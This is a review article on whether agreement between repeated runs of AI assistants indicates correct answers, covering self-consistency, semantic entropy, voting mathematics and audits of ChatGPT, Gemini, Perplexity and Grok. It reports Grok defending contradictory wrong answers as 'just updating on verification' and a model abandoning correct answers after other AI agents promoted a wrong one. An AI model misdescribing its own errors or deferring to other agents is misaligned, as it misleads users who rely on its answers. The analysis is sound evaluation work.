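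Variance components can also save effort. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used them to allocate a fixed number of model calls when estimating scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. This roughly halved the error, measured against the answer key. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, Messing found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the right value less often as the sample grew, because more data narrowed the intervals without removing the error from using a particular grading model and prompt.

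Variance components are estimated imprecisely when the sample is small. Kishore's estimate of the variance between models was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136 because it came from only three models. Testers can easily add more wordings, and Kishore recommends using six to ten. But few assistants are widely used, so testers can seldom treat them as a large random sample and will usually do better to report each one separately.

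## Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Agreement between runs is evidence that an answer is correct when an assistant's mistakes vary from run to run, because wrong answers then seldom match. In that case, it is reasonable to trust an answer more if the assistant gives it in all of ten runs than if it gives it in six. But if the assistant makes the same mistake in every run, the runs agree just as well, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is correct.

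### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the best-known method that relies on agreement. Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Show the model a few worked examples along with the question, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample many responses, which may reason in different ways.
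3. Set the reasoning aside, group the final answers, and return the most common one.

The accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 responses per question. Wang and colleagues suggest that different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different wrong answers. Accuracy on four tests of commonsense and science rose less, by 1.1 to 6.3 percentage points, partly because some of the scores were already high.

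Newer models may gain less from self-consistency. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025) tested it on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.2%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 68.2% to 67.7%. These are differences of three questions and one question, so they could easily be due to chance.

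### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing a model's answers to the same question can also help detect errors. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact well and differ if it is guessing.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used this to check long texts sentence by sentence. The model writes a main response and then 20 more to the same prompt. In the most accurate version, a language model judges whether each extra response supports each sentence of the main one. A sentence's score is the share of extra responses that do not support it, so a high score suggests that the sentence may be false.

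Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people, and found errors in 73% of the sentences. A passage's average score correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of its inaccuracy. Using only four extra responses lowered the correlation to 0.76.

For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten responses, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the entropy across the groups, which they call semantic entropy. When they asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right answer about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated without grouping by meaning, and would be 50% for guessing.

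Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

### The premises of the inference

The inference from "most runs agree" to "the answer is probably correct" has three premises:

- The runs err independently, so an error in one run does not make an error in another more likely.
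- The errors scatter, so wrong runs tend to give different wrong answers.
- The correct answer is the most likely single answer.

If all of these hold, the leading answer is probably correct, and adding runs makes it more likely to be correct.

The simplest case has two possible answers and five independent runs. If each run is right with probability p, the chance that at least three are right is

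p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

For p = 0.7 this is 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309, or about 84%, so the vote is more accurate than a single run. For p = 0.4 it is 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230, or about 32%, so the vote is less accurate, because voting raises the probability of whichever answer was already more likely.

With more than two possible answers, voting can help even a system that is right only 40% of the time. Suppose the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers. A vote of five runs, with ties broken at random, is then right about 60% of the time. Individual runs are no more accurate, but because the errors are spread out, the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one.

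Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, state as a general rule that the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows, whether or not that answer is right. When it is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

Average accuracy cannot show whether a majority vote across repeated runs will help. Suppose a system averages 70% accuracy on many questions with two possible answers. If it is right in 70% of runs on every question, a five-run vote raises its accuracy to 84%. If it is always right on half of the questions and right in 40% of runs on the rest, the vote lowers its accuracy to 66%.

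### Unanimous and wrong

Complete agreement looks like especially strong evidence. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the formula for a question with two possible answers. If K independent advisers are each right with probability p and all agree, the chance that they are right is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

If five advisers independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each has a 70% chance of being right, a unanimous answer has a 98.6% chance of being correct. However, Sasahara and colleagues warn that unanimous panels are less reliable when the advisers make similar errors.

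A modest amount of shared error can make agreement much weaker evidence of truth. Suppose that on one question in ten, every run gives the same wrong answer, and that on the others, each run is independently right with probability p = 0.7. The chance that five matching answers are right is about 60%. For ten matching answers, it falls to about 20%. Ten independent runs with this accuracy would rarely all agree, so a shared error becomes the more likely explanation. The effect is weaker for more accurate systems. With p = 0.95, the chance is about 87% for five matching answers and 84% for ten.

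In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in real models. They compared the answer a model gave at temperature 0 with 15 sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy did not help detect these errors. It ranked them above correct answers only 36% to 54% of the time, depending on the model and test, compared with 82% to 92% for other errors. This follows almost directly from the definition, since answers with the same meaning have little or no entropy.

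In their comparison of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they repeated the same wrong answer across samples about as often as the smaller ones, or slightly more often. If this pattern continues in newer models, asking again will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

### How often consistent answers are right

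Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured both how often models are consistent and how often their consistent answers are right. Their threshold for consistency was again nine matching answers out of ten. These are some of their results on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test with four options per question:

| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Consistent answers that were right | Average accuracy |
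|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 71% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 80.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.3 | 96% | 84% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.0 | 87% | 88% | 82.3% |

The larger models were much more consistent, but their consistency was weak evidence that an answer was right. At temperature 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B answered 98% of the questions consistently, and those answers were hardly more accurate than its answers overall. It gave a consistent wrong answer to 18% of all questions.

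Raising the temperature made consistent answers rarer but more often correct. Agreement is more informative when sampling could easily have produced different answers. A company could make its product look very stable by lowering the temperature, and users would then learn less from getting the same answer twice.

A model's consistent answers can be less accurate than its answers overall. On MedQA, a set of five-option medical exam questions, BioMistral-7B at temperature 0.3 answered 75% of the questions consistently, but only 34% of those answers were right, compared with 37% of its answers overall. At temperature 0.7, only 20% of its consistent answers were right, the rate expected from random guessing.

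These are all older open models answering multiple-choice questions without web search. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that the larger ones may have seen some of the test questions in training, which would inflate the number of consistent correct answers.

### When misleading text enters the prompt

A model that gives the same correct answer every time may still change it when the prompt contains misleading context. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added such context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that other AI agents preferred that answer.

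Xu and colleagues propose testing related facts as well. They wrote an average of about eight "neighbour" questions for each of 2,000 questions, such as questions about other facts concerning the same person. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours. For example, if a model answers the main question correctly in every sample and its two neighbours correctly in 90% and 40% of samples, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

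They then took questions that a model had answered correctly in every sample, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. Simply repeating the questions could not separate these groups, because both started with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. In one test, the model read messages from other AI agents that promoted a wrong answer or discussed a misleading alternative. Across four models, accuracy fell to 81–88% in the high-scoring groups and 71–77% in the low-scoring groups. A test with misleading documents produced a slightly smaller gap.

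When an assistant searches the web, every page it retrieves becomes part of the prompt. Thirty matching answers given without search are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will answer after it retrieves a misleading page.

Neighbourhood consistency is hard to apply to changing facts, though. Calculating the score requires the correct answers to all the questions, and Xu and colleagues deliberately excluded facts that change over time. Resistance to new text is also not always good, because a model that keeps its answer when a page contradicts it will resist a false report but may equally resist a true one, such as news that a minister has resigned.

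### Why recent changes are the hardest case

All three premises can fail together when a fact has just changed. For example, if a system answers from memory after an officeholder has left, every run relies on the same outdated training data, so the errors are not independent. The errors also do not scatter, because the previous officeholder's name is an obvious answer for every run. The new name may have almost no chance of appearing, and the models in Kale's test never answered correctly without a search.

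Searching helps, but runs that find the same page can all repeat its errors. If a local news site publishes the wrong registration deadline and appears first in the search results, twenty runs may give that date. Their agreement shows only that they found the same report. Citing several sites adds little evidence if the sites copied the date from each other.

A majority of sources can be out of date even if every one was accurate when written. Suppose a governor resigns immediately, and the share of runs that name the successor grows as new reports replace old ones in the search results. The shares in this table are made up, and all other runs name the former governor.

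| Runs that name the successor | Chance that a five-run vote names the successor | Pairwise agreement between single runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 82% |
| 40% | 32% | 52% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% |
| 90% | 99% | 82% |

Voting delays the correction at first. When 40% of single runs give the updated answer, only 32% of votes do. Voting does better than a single run only after more than half of single runs give the updated answer.

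As repeated runs shift from an outdated answer to the current one, agreement is as high at the start as at the end, although the most common answer is wrong at the start and right at the end. A method such as semantic entropy would show the most uncertainty around the middle. Early on, the one run in ten that disagrees is correct, and a tester who dismissed it as noise would miss the change. The dates of the sources are better evidence of which answer is current than the number of runs that give each answer.

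### Voting as a remedy

A company could still make its assistant's answers more stable by generating several drafts of each answer and returning the most common one. The following figures apply when there are two possible answers and the drafts are independent.

| Drafts per answer | Accuracy if each draft is right 70% of the time | Chance that two users get the same answer | Accuracy if each draft is right 40% of the time | Chance that two users get the same answer |
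|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 98% | 97% | 15% | 74% |

Voting makes the answers more stable whether the correct or the wrong answer is more likely, but when the wrong answer is more likely, it also makes them less accurate. Users would then see fewer contradictions and have less reason to check the answers.

Tests on factual questions suggest that combining answers has limited benefits. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of combining answers on five benchmarks and found no consistent gain in accuracy over a single sample, even with 25 times the computation. An assistant that searches the web would also have to search separately for each draft. If all the drafts used the same search results, voting could reduce the variation from sampling but could not correct errors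 in those pages.

Asking different models might help more, since their errors may differ. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across models was better than self-consistency at choosing among 12 answers written by one model. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, cross-model agreement chose the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for self-consistency. Tan and colleagues examined questions to which one Qwen model consistently gave the same wrong answer. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

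But on other questions, models often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. The 87% and the 9.6% are not directly comparable, because the Colombian figure covers only models that were wrong, and multiple choice offers few wrong answers. For breaking news, different assistants may also rely on the same few reports.

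Extra runs are probably more useful for deciding when to check an answer than for choosing one. If the answers disagree, the system could search again, look for a more recent source or abstain. Farquhar and colleagues found that declining to answer the questions with the highest semantic entropy made the remaining answers more accurate. Checking every disagreement would produce some unnecessary checks. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will almost always have a correct majority, but at least two of them will dissent in about 61% of cases.

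A system that checks its answer only when its drafts disagree will miss an error that all the drafts share. For questions with an official source, such as when registration closes, the system should therefore always look up the current official page, even when its drafts agree. This may also take less work than writing 25 drafts.

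## What repeated tests of deployed assistants have found

The most direct evidence on the stability of public assistants comes from Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, who ran each of 200 questions 50 times on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, separately for Germany and the United States. Two runs of the same question listed a different item first 32% of the time. However, all the questions asked for lists, and most had answers that do not change quickly. Tests on news and public policy came closer to fast-changing facts, but they involved asking questions daily or only once, so they are better evidence about accuracy and updating than about stability.

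### 60,000 answers in four days

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected 60,000 responses from the assistants' public websites between July 11 and 14, 2026, without logging in. The responses form 1,200 sets, each containing 50 runs of one question on one assistant for one country. Nine in ten sets finished within about 11 minutes on ChatGPT and 6 minutes on the other two assistants, but five sets took over an hour.

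The 200 questions were split evenly among five topics: facts, health, science, local matters and products. One asked for the main crops grown in the United States, and another for five robot vacuum cleaners that work well in apartments with pets. The team took 150 of the questions from GEO-Bench, a collection used to study AI search, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote the other 50 themselves.

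| | Two runs agree on the first item | Jaccard overlap | Rank-biased overlap | Sets in which the first item varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 72% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Gemini | 66% | 0.60 | 0.68 | 74% |
| Perplexity | 66% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 81% |
| All three | 68% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 74% |

All 50 runs named the same first item in 315 of the 1,200 sets, but returned the same full list in only 65.

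How much a disagreement matters depends on how much of the answer people read. When two runs put different items first, both lists still contained both items in 41% of cases, so someone who read the whole list would have noticed little more than a change of order. In another 23% of cases, neither list contained the other's first item. Two lists with exactly the same items started with different ones 8% of the time.

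For the first item, agreement between two different assistants was on average about 20 percentage points lower than the mean agreement between runs of each one. Since runs of the same assistant agreed 68% of the time, this implies that two people using different assistants get a different first item about half the time.

### When eight runs are too few

Schulte and colleagues had recommended seven or eight runs for checking whether a brand or source appears in an assistant's answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tested whether that many runs are also enough to find the item an assistant most often puts first. They drew many random samples from each set of 50 runs and counted how often the most common first item in the sample was also the most common in the full set.

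Eight runs almost always found the leading item when it was at least 40 percentage points ahead of the next one, as it was in 71% of the sets analysed. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs found the leader 51% of the time and 25 runs found it 60% of the time. Fifty runs may themselves give the wrong leader when the gap is this small, and allowing for this raised the figures to 53% and 65%.

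These results fit the earlier calculation that a gap of 10 points can require about 240 runs. Only 88 of 1,033 sets were close races, but a tester can't know in advance which questions will produce them.

Estimating how much the lists agree was easier. With eight runs, the estimated rank-biased overlap was within about 0.15 of the full set's value nine times out of ten. With 25 runs, it was within about 0.08.

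### Searches, sources and elapsed time

Runs that cited the same websites gave only slightly more similar lists, which suggests that different web searches did not cause most of the variation. Within a set, the correlation between shared websites and similar lists was between 0.06 and 0.11, depending on the assistant, so shared websites accounted for about 1% of the variance in similarity or less. Pairs of ChatGPT runs with the same search query had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82 when they cited the same websites and 0.77 when they cited different ones.

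In 298 of its 400 sets, Perplexity used a single search query throughout, and the websites it displayed had an average overlap of 0.85 between runs. Yet its lists were no more stable than Gemini's. This suggests that much of the variation arose after the search, while the system was choosing and ordering items. It doesn't prove this, because two runs can use different pages of one website or different extracts from one page, and the displayed sources are an incomplete record of what the system read.

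Elapsed time did not explain the disagreement either. The correlation between the time separating two runs and the similarity of their lists was between −0.002 and 0.009, based on about 480,000 pairs of runs per assistant. Runs made several minutes apart were as similar as runs made close together, as expected if chance caused the differences. The study does not show what happens over days or weeks, and the team makes no claim about this.

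### From lists to fast-changing facts

Stability depended mostly on the individual question. Differences between questions accounted for 69% of the variance in rank-biased overlap across sets, though chance alone would have produced about 17%. Topic accounted for 3%, the choice of assistant for about 1%, and country for almost nothing. Objective questions scored about 0.22 higher than subjective ones after adjustment for other features. Questions about facts scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than those on the other four topics, but these differences could be due to chance.

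The study also examined whether answers that depend on the date are less stable. Four language models labelled each question by whether its answer was stable, current or tied to a stated period. Overlap was 0.06 higher for stable questions than for questions about current matters (95% interval −0.02 to 0.13), and 0.08 higher for questions with a stated period (−0.06 to 0.20). Both intervals include zero, so there was no clear association.

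This is weak evidence that answers about fast-changing facts are as stable as answers about other facts, because the test could have included few questions about very recent events. The team kept only questions from the two collections that a language model had classified as stable over time, then removed any that contained time-bound words.

The team also rejected questions with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics, so the 32% figure doesn't estimate how often two neighbours would get different dates for an election. That rate could be lower, because an election has one date, while a list of crops can have several reasonable orders. The rate could be higher for a fact that changed this morning, because some runs may find yesterday's pages and others today's.

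Questions that the researchers wrote themselves had an overlap about 0.13 to 0.15 higher than questions from the two collections. Tests that rely on carefully written questions may therefore make assistants look more stable than they are for ordinary users.

### Asking every day for ten weeks

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff then assessed several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand.

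The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the most sensitive ones. But some presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. Several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

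Full Fact uses a single criterion, consistency, to assess whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is asked in different ways. Taken literally, this criterion would penalize a chatbot for correctly replacing last month's benefit rate with the new one, although the same change would raise its score for timeliness, another of Full Fact's five criteria.

The report's title describes an answer that was wrong on Sunday and right on Monday. A change like this can come from an update to the facts, the evidence or the product, or from chance alone. Suppose a system answers a question correctly in 80% of runs and nothing about it changes. If a tester asks once a day, a right answer will follow a wrong one in 16% of pairs of consecutive days (0.2 × 0.8). Over ten weeks, that is about 11 apparent corrections and about 11 apparent relapses.

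In a long series of daily answers, one lasting switch suggests an update, while frequent switching suggests chance. To compare any two days, though, the tester needs several runs on each day. The next table shows the chance that exactly one of two runs is correct.

| Correct runs on Sunday | Correct runs on Monday | Two runs on the same day | One run on each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
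| 20% | 80% | 32% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All the disagreement in the first row is due to a change between the days, while all of it in the last row is due to chance. A tester who asked the question once on each day could see a wrong answer followed by a right one in all three cases. Extra disagreement between days shows that something changed, but the tester still needs a dated answer key to know whether the fact or the assistant changed.

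Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a plan to make the benchmark public and auditable. If the release includes the dated answers, other researchers could count how often the answers switched.

### Fact checks as new evidence

In a separate project, the charity Full Fact tested how chatbots respond when new evidence appears. From February 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims it was about to fact-check, and asked again after publishing each article. By August it had reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six afterwards. The analysis does not give the number of claims tested, so error rates cannot be calculated.

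Some corrections were probably legitimate updates. Every model that had mistaken a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window for a real one corrected itself after the fact check appeared. In other cases, the chatbots mentioned the fact checks in their new answers, which is much better evidence that the fact checks caused the corrections than the change of answer alone.

New evidence did not always help. Two Gemini models still described an AI-generated image of Earth as a real picture from the Artemis II moon mission. Grok at first attributed an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check, it dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. A tester who checked only for the invented quotation would have recorded an improvement.

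### Google's objection to developer access

Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that does not represent how most people use AI. It said the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when Google tried them. OpenAI made a similar objection about ChatGPT, adding that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the images and videos themselves. Full Fact replied that it could not tell which versions people were using in apps or online.

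Scarso and colleagues found that a company's website and its developer interface can respond very differently to the same question, so the error rate and stability measured on one may not hold for the other.

But Google's retest does not show that the public product would have avoided the errors. Google ran it after Full Fact had published its fact checks and contacted the company, so the website had evidence that was missing from the first round. In Full Fact's second round, once that evidence was online, some models also answered correctly through developer access. Google's statement does not give the number of runs, so it is unclear what "consistently" means. The criticism that the models were out of date applies less to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's most recent generation. That model also made errors and repeated two of them after the fact checks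 appeared.

To settle this, a tester would have to send the same questions to the website and the developer version at the same time, several times each, before the fact check is published. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues avoided the problem by using the public websites, but they tested without logging in, so their results may not hold for people with saved chats and personal settings.

### One answer to each news question

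Most accuracy tests collect one answer per question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a large example. This February 2026 audit also used developer access, with web search switched on. Each day for 14 days, the team generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC News reports in six languages. Six chatbots each answered all 2,100 questions once, giving 12,600 responses. The software repeated a question only if it could not identify which option the chatbot had chosen.

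Suzgun and colleagues asked new questions each day, so their daily scores measure the stability of chatbots' accuracy, not of their answers. They describe the top three chatbots as stable because daily accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1 to 2 percentage points, but the choice of questions alone would produce about that much variation. GPT-5, for example, was right 85% of the time. With 150 questions a day, that implies a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 150), or 2.9 points, which is exactly what the team observed. The daily scores therefore give no sign that performance drifted during the two weeks, and they don't show whether a second person would have got the same answer.

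Accuracy limits how often exactly one of two people gets a correct answer. If the average accuracy is a, the chance is at most 2a(1 − a). This maximum is about 8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which is 95.6% accurate, and about 26% for GPT-5.

These limits apply to multiple-choice questions. On one day in April, the team asked questions both with and without answer options, and average accuracy was 87% with options and about 70% without them. At 70% accuracy, the upper limit is about 42%. The true figure could be anywhere between zero and the limit, and only repeated runs can narrow the range.

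The audit is more informative about where unstable answers might come from. More than 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or relied on a different source with different details. According to Stanford HAI, one chatbot was asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. It answered 10%, based on an English-language industry website, while the BBC Hindi article said 7%. Repeating the question would show whether the chatbot always relies on the English page or sometimes finds the Hindi article. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages, so the Hindi questions would be good ones to repeat first.

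Small mistakes in a question also greatly reduced accuracy. When the team changed one detail of a real event, such as who had said something, the accuracy of four chatbots fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Two people who remember the same news story slightly differently may get very different answers, even from a system that always gives the same answer to the same words.

Language also mattered in earlier political tests. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), an audit of how chatbots handle Russian disinformation about the war in Ukraine, found that they were especially likely to give no relevant response to questions in Russian. In all the languages tested, they struggled with the number of Russian soldiers killed. That number changes quickly and has no agreed value, so a tester would need to choose an authoritative source before trying to separate errors from updates.

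### What "high variance" means in CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 models on questions about British public services, such as benefits, taxes and immigration. The team, led by the Open Data Institute (ODI) in London, used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from the government website gov.uk. They tested most models on 7,355 of the questions and the ChatGPT models on 500.

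The scoring method splits each response into separate claims and compares them with the facts in the expected answer. If the expected answer contains eight facts and six of a model's ten claims match them, its precision is 6/10 and its recall is 6/8. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or 0.67. When the models were given no example answers, their average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87.

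ODI said that all the models showed "extremely high variance", which it took as a sign of unreliability. The standard deviations, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, measure how much scores differed from one question to another, not how much answers changed when a question was repeated. A model that gave exactly the same answer every time someone asked a question could have the same variance.

Each model answered each question once without examples and once with three examples of good answers. These two answers are not repeated runs, because the prompts were different. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the sampling variation that users of a consumer app would see. The benchmark does not yet cover web search.

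Part of the spread may come from the scoring. A claim counts as supported only if the expected answer contains the same information, so extra information lowers the score even when it is true. When given no examples, the models made on average 5 to 17 more claims per question than the expected answer contained.

Most scores on the benchmark were high, but a minority were very low, and the models declined to answer less than 2% of the time. Someone with an unusual question about public information might therefore get a poor answer without any warning. Majithia and colleagues also point out that gov.uk changes constantly, so the benchmark's expected answers soon become outdated unless someone updates them.

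*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a recent Google DeepMind benchmark that measures how often models get easy questions right every time they are asked. The best score is 92.4%, for a model from a rival company. The score combines accuracy and stability, because a model fails a question whether it answers wrongly once or every time. As with unanimity, a high score is harder to reach with more runs.

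The main tests differ most in how often they repeated each question and over what period:

| Test | Questions | Runs of each question per system | Collection window | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | 200 requests for lists | 50 per country | Usually minutes | Two runs put a different item first 32% of the time. |
| Full Fact, daily benchmark | 22 analysed by hand | Daily | Ten weeks | Many answers were accurate, but some were outdated and a few clearly inconsistent. |
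| Full Fact, claims test | Claims it was fact-checking | Before and after each fact check | Sometimes days | There were 39 major errors, some of which the models later corrected. |
| Suzgun and colleagues | 2,100 about same-day news | One | None, as the test had no repeats | The best chatbots exceeded 90% accuracy on multiple choice. |
| Majithia and colleagues | Up to 7,355 about public services | One with examples and one without | None, as the prompts differed | Scores varied widely between questions. |

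## What public records of real use show

When someone on X tags Grok under a post and asks "is this true?", the question and answer are both public and timestamped. Hundreds of people may ask much the same thing under a popular post, some of them in the same minute. Grok's replies therefore resemble the results of a repeated test. Conversations with ChatGPT or Gemini are normally private, so outsiders can't compare them in this way.

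The questions are also unusually uniform. According to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in the six months after it joined X.

Grok's replies may be affected by the thread around a question, so they are not quite equivalent to test runs. A log of replies can come close to measuring answer stability, but with less control than a test.

### Hundreds of replies about one video

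The clearest case is from June 2025, in the first days of a war between Israel and Iran. An X user posted an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, insisted that it was real, and challenged others to check it with Grok. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, by DFRLab, a research lab that investigates online disinformation, reports that the uploader himself tagged Grok, which called the video "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking Grok about the video, which reached more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies.

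Grok's replies contradicted each other, sometimes within the same minute. Some denied that the airport had been destroyed, while others said strikes had damaged it. Some attributed the damage to a Houthi missile attack on Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport on May 4, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

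Then a community note appeared under the post. The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Before the note, 31% of Grok's replies affirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share was 34% including replies that confirmed damage but named another airport. Afterwards the replies became more accurate. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was not authentic, though some replies still treated the video as real.

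The 31% gives an estimate of how often two users got conflicting answers. For two random replies from before the note, the chance that exactly one affirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport is

2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.43.

This 43% depends on treating the questions as equivalent, although DFRLab describes the prompts only as similar. It also depends on grouping all the other replies together, so a reply that called the video fake counts as agreeing with one that placed it in Beirut. Two replies would have differed more often on the fuller question of what the video showed.

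Reading 43% as the risk that two people asking at the same moment received conflicting replies also assumes that the share of affirming replies stayed near 31% throughout. If 62% of replies had affirmed the damage in the first half of the period and none had in the second, the overall share would still be 31%, but two people asking at the same moment would have received conflicting replies only about 24% of the time on average. Any such drift lowers the risk, so 43% is a maximum for this yes-or-no point if simultaneous replies were independent. Drift can't explain all the contradictions, though, since some conflicting replies came within a minute of each other.

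The video was fake all along, but the available evidence changed when the note appeared, so a difference between an early reply and a late one may be legitimate updating. The contradictions among the early replies were instability, as were the later replies that did not reflect the note.

DFRLab found the opposite pattern under another post from the same days, which alleged that Esmail Qaani, an Iranian general, worked for Israel and had found safety there. The post's author had made it before as an April Fool's joke, but this time it got more than four million views. In the more than 170 replies that DFRLab examined, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. If 170 independent replies contain no exception, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 2%, in which case two users would get different responses less than 4% of the time.

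A single stability figure for Grok would not have described either post well. DFRLab picked these cases because they were striking, so they don't show how common either pattern was.

### Evidence that arrives while people are asking

On February 28, 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) documents three different answers Grok gave about a video of the aftermath. On March 1, Grok told some users that the video showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, and others that it showed a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul. Later that day, it correctly told some users that the video came from Minab. When people accused it of lying, Grok replied that it was "just updating on verification".

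New information may explain the change to Minab, since news organisations were verifying the footage at the time. It is a poor explanation for the difference between Peshawar and Kabul, because neither answer was ever right. Misleading posts about both places were circulating on X and may have influenced the replies, but an assistant that repeats whichever rumour it finds is not usefully updating its answers.

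The evidence was changing quickly. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts how often Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker. The number rose from 3 on February 27 to 147 on February 28 and 214 on March 1. Higher overall traffic cannot account for most of this rise, since RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* puts mentions of Grok at 1.8 million on February 28, only 42% above the daily average of 1.27 million. Many more people were asking about Iran, and Factnameh was publishing relevant checks. Comparing a morning reply with an evening reply on such a day would not separate changes due to new evidence from random variation.

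### Three large collections of replies

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) set out to collect every English-language fact-check request that X users made to Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025. The latest version, from September 2026, counts 1,555,275 requests, according to Wack and Warren. It also compares Grok with three professional fact-checkers, who rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

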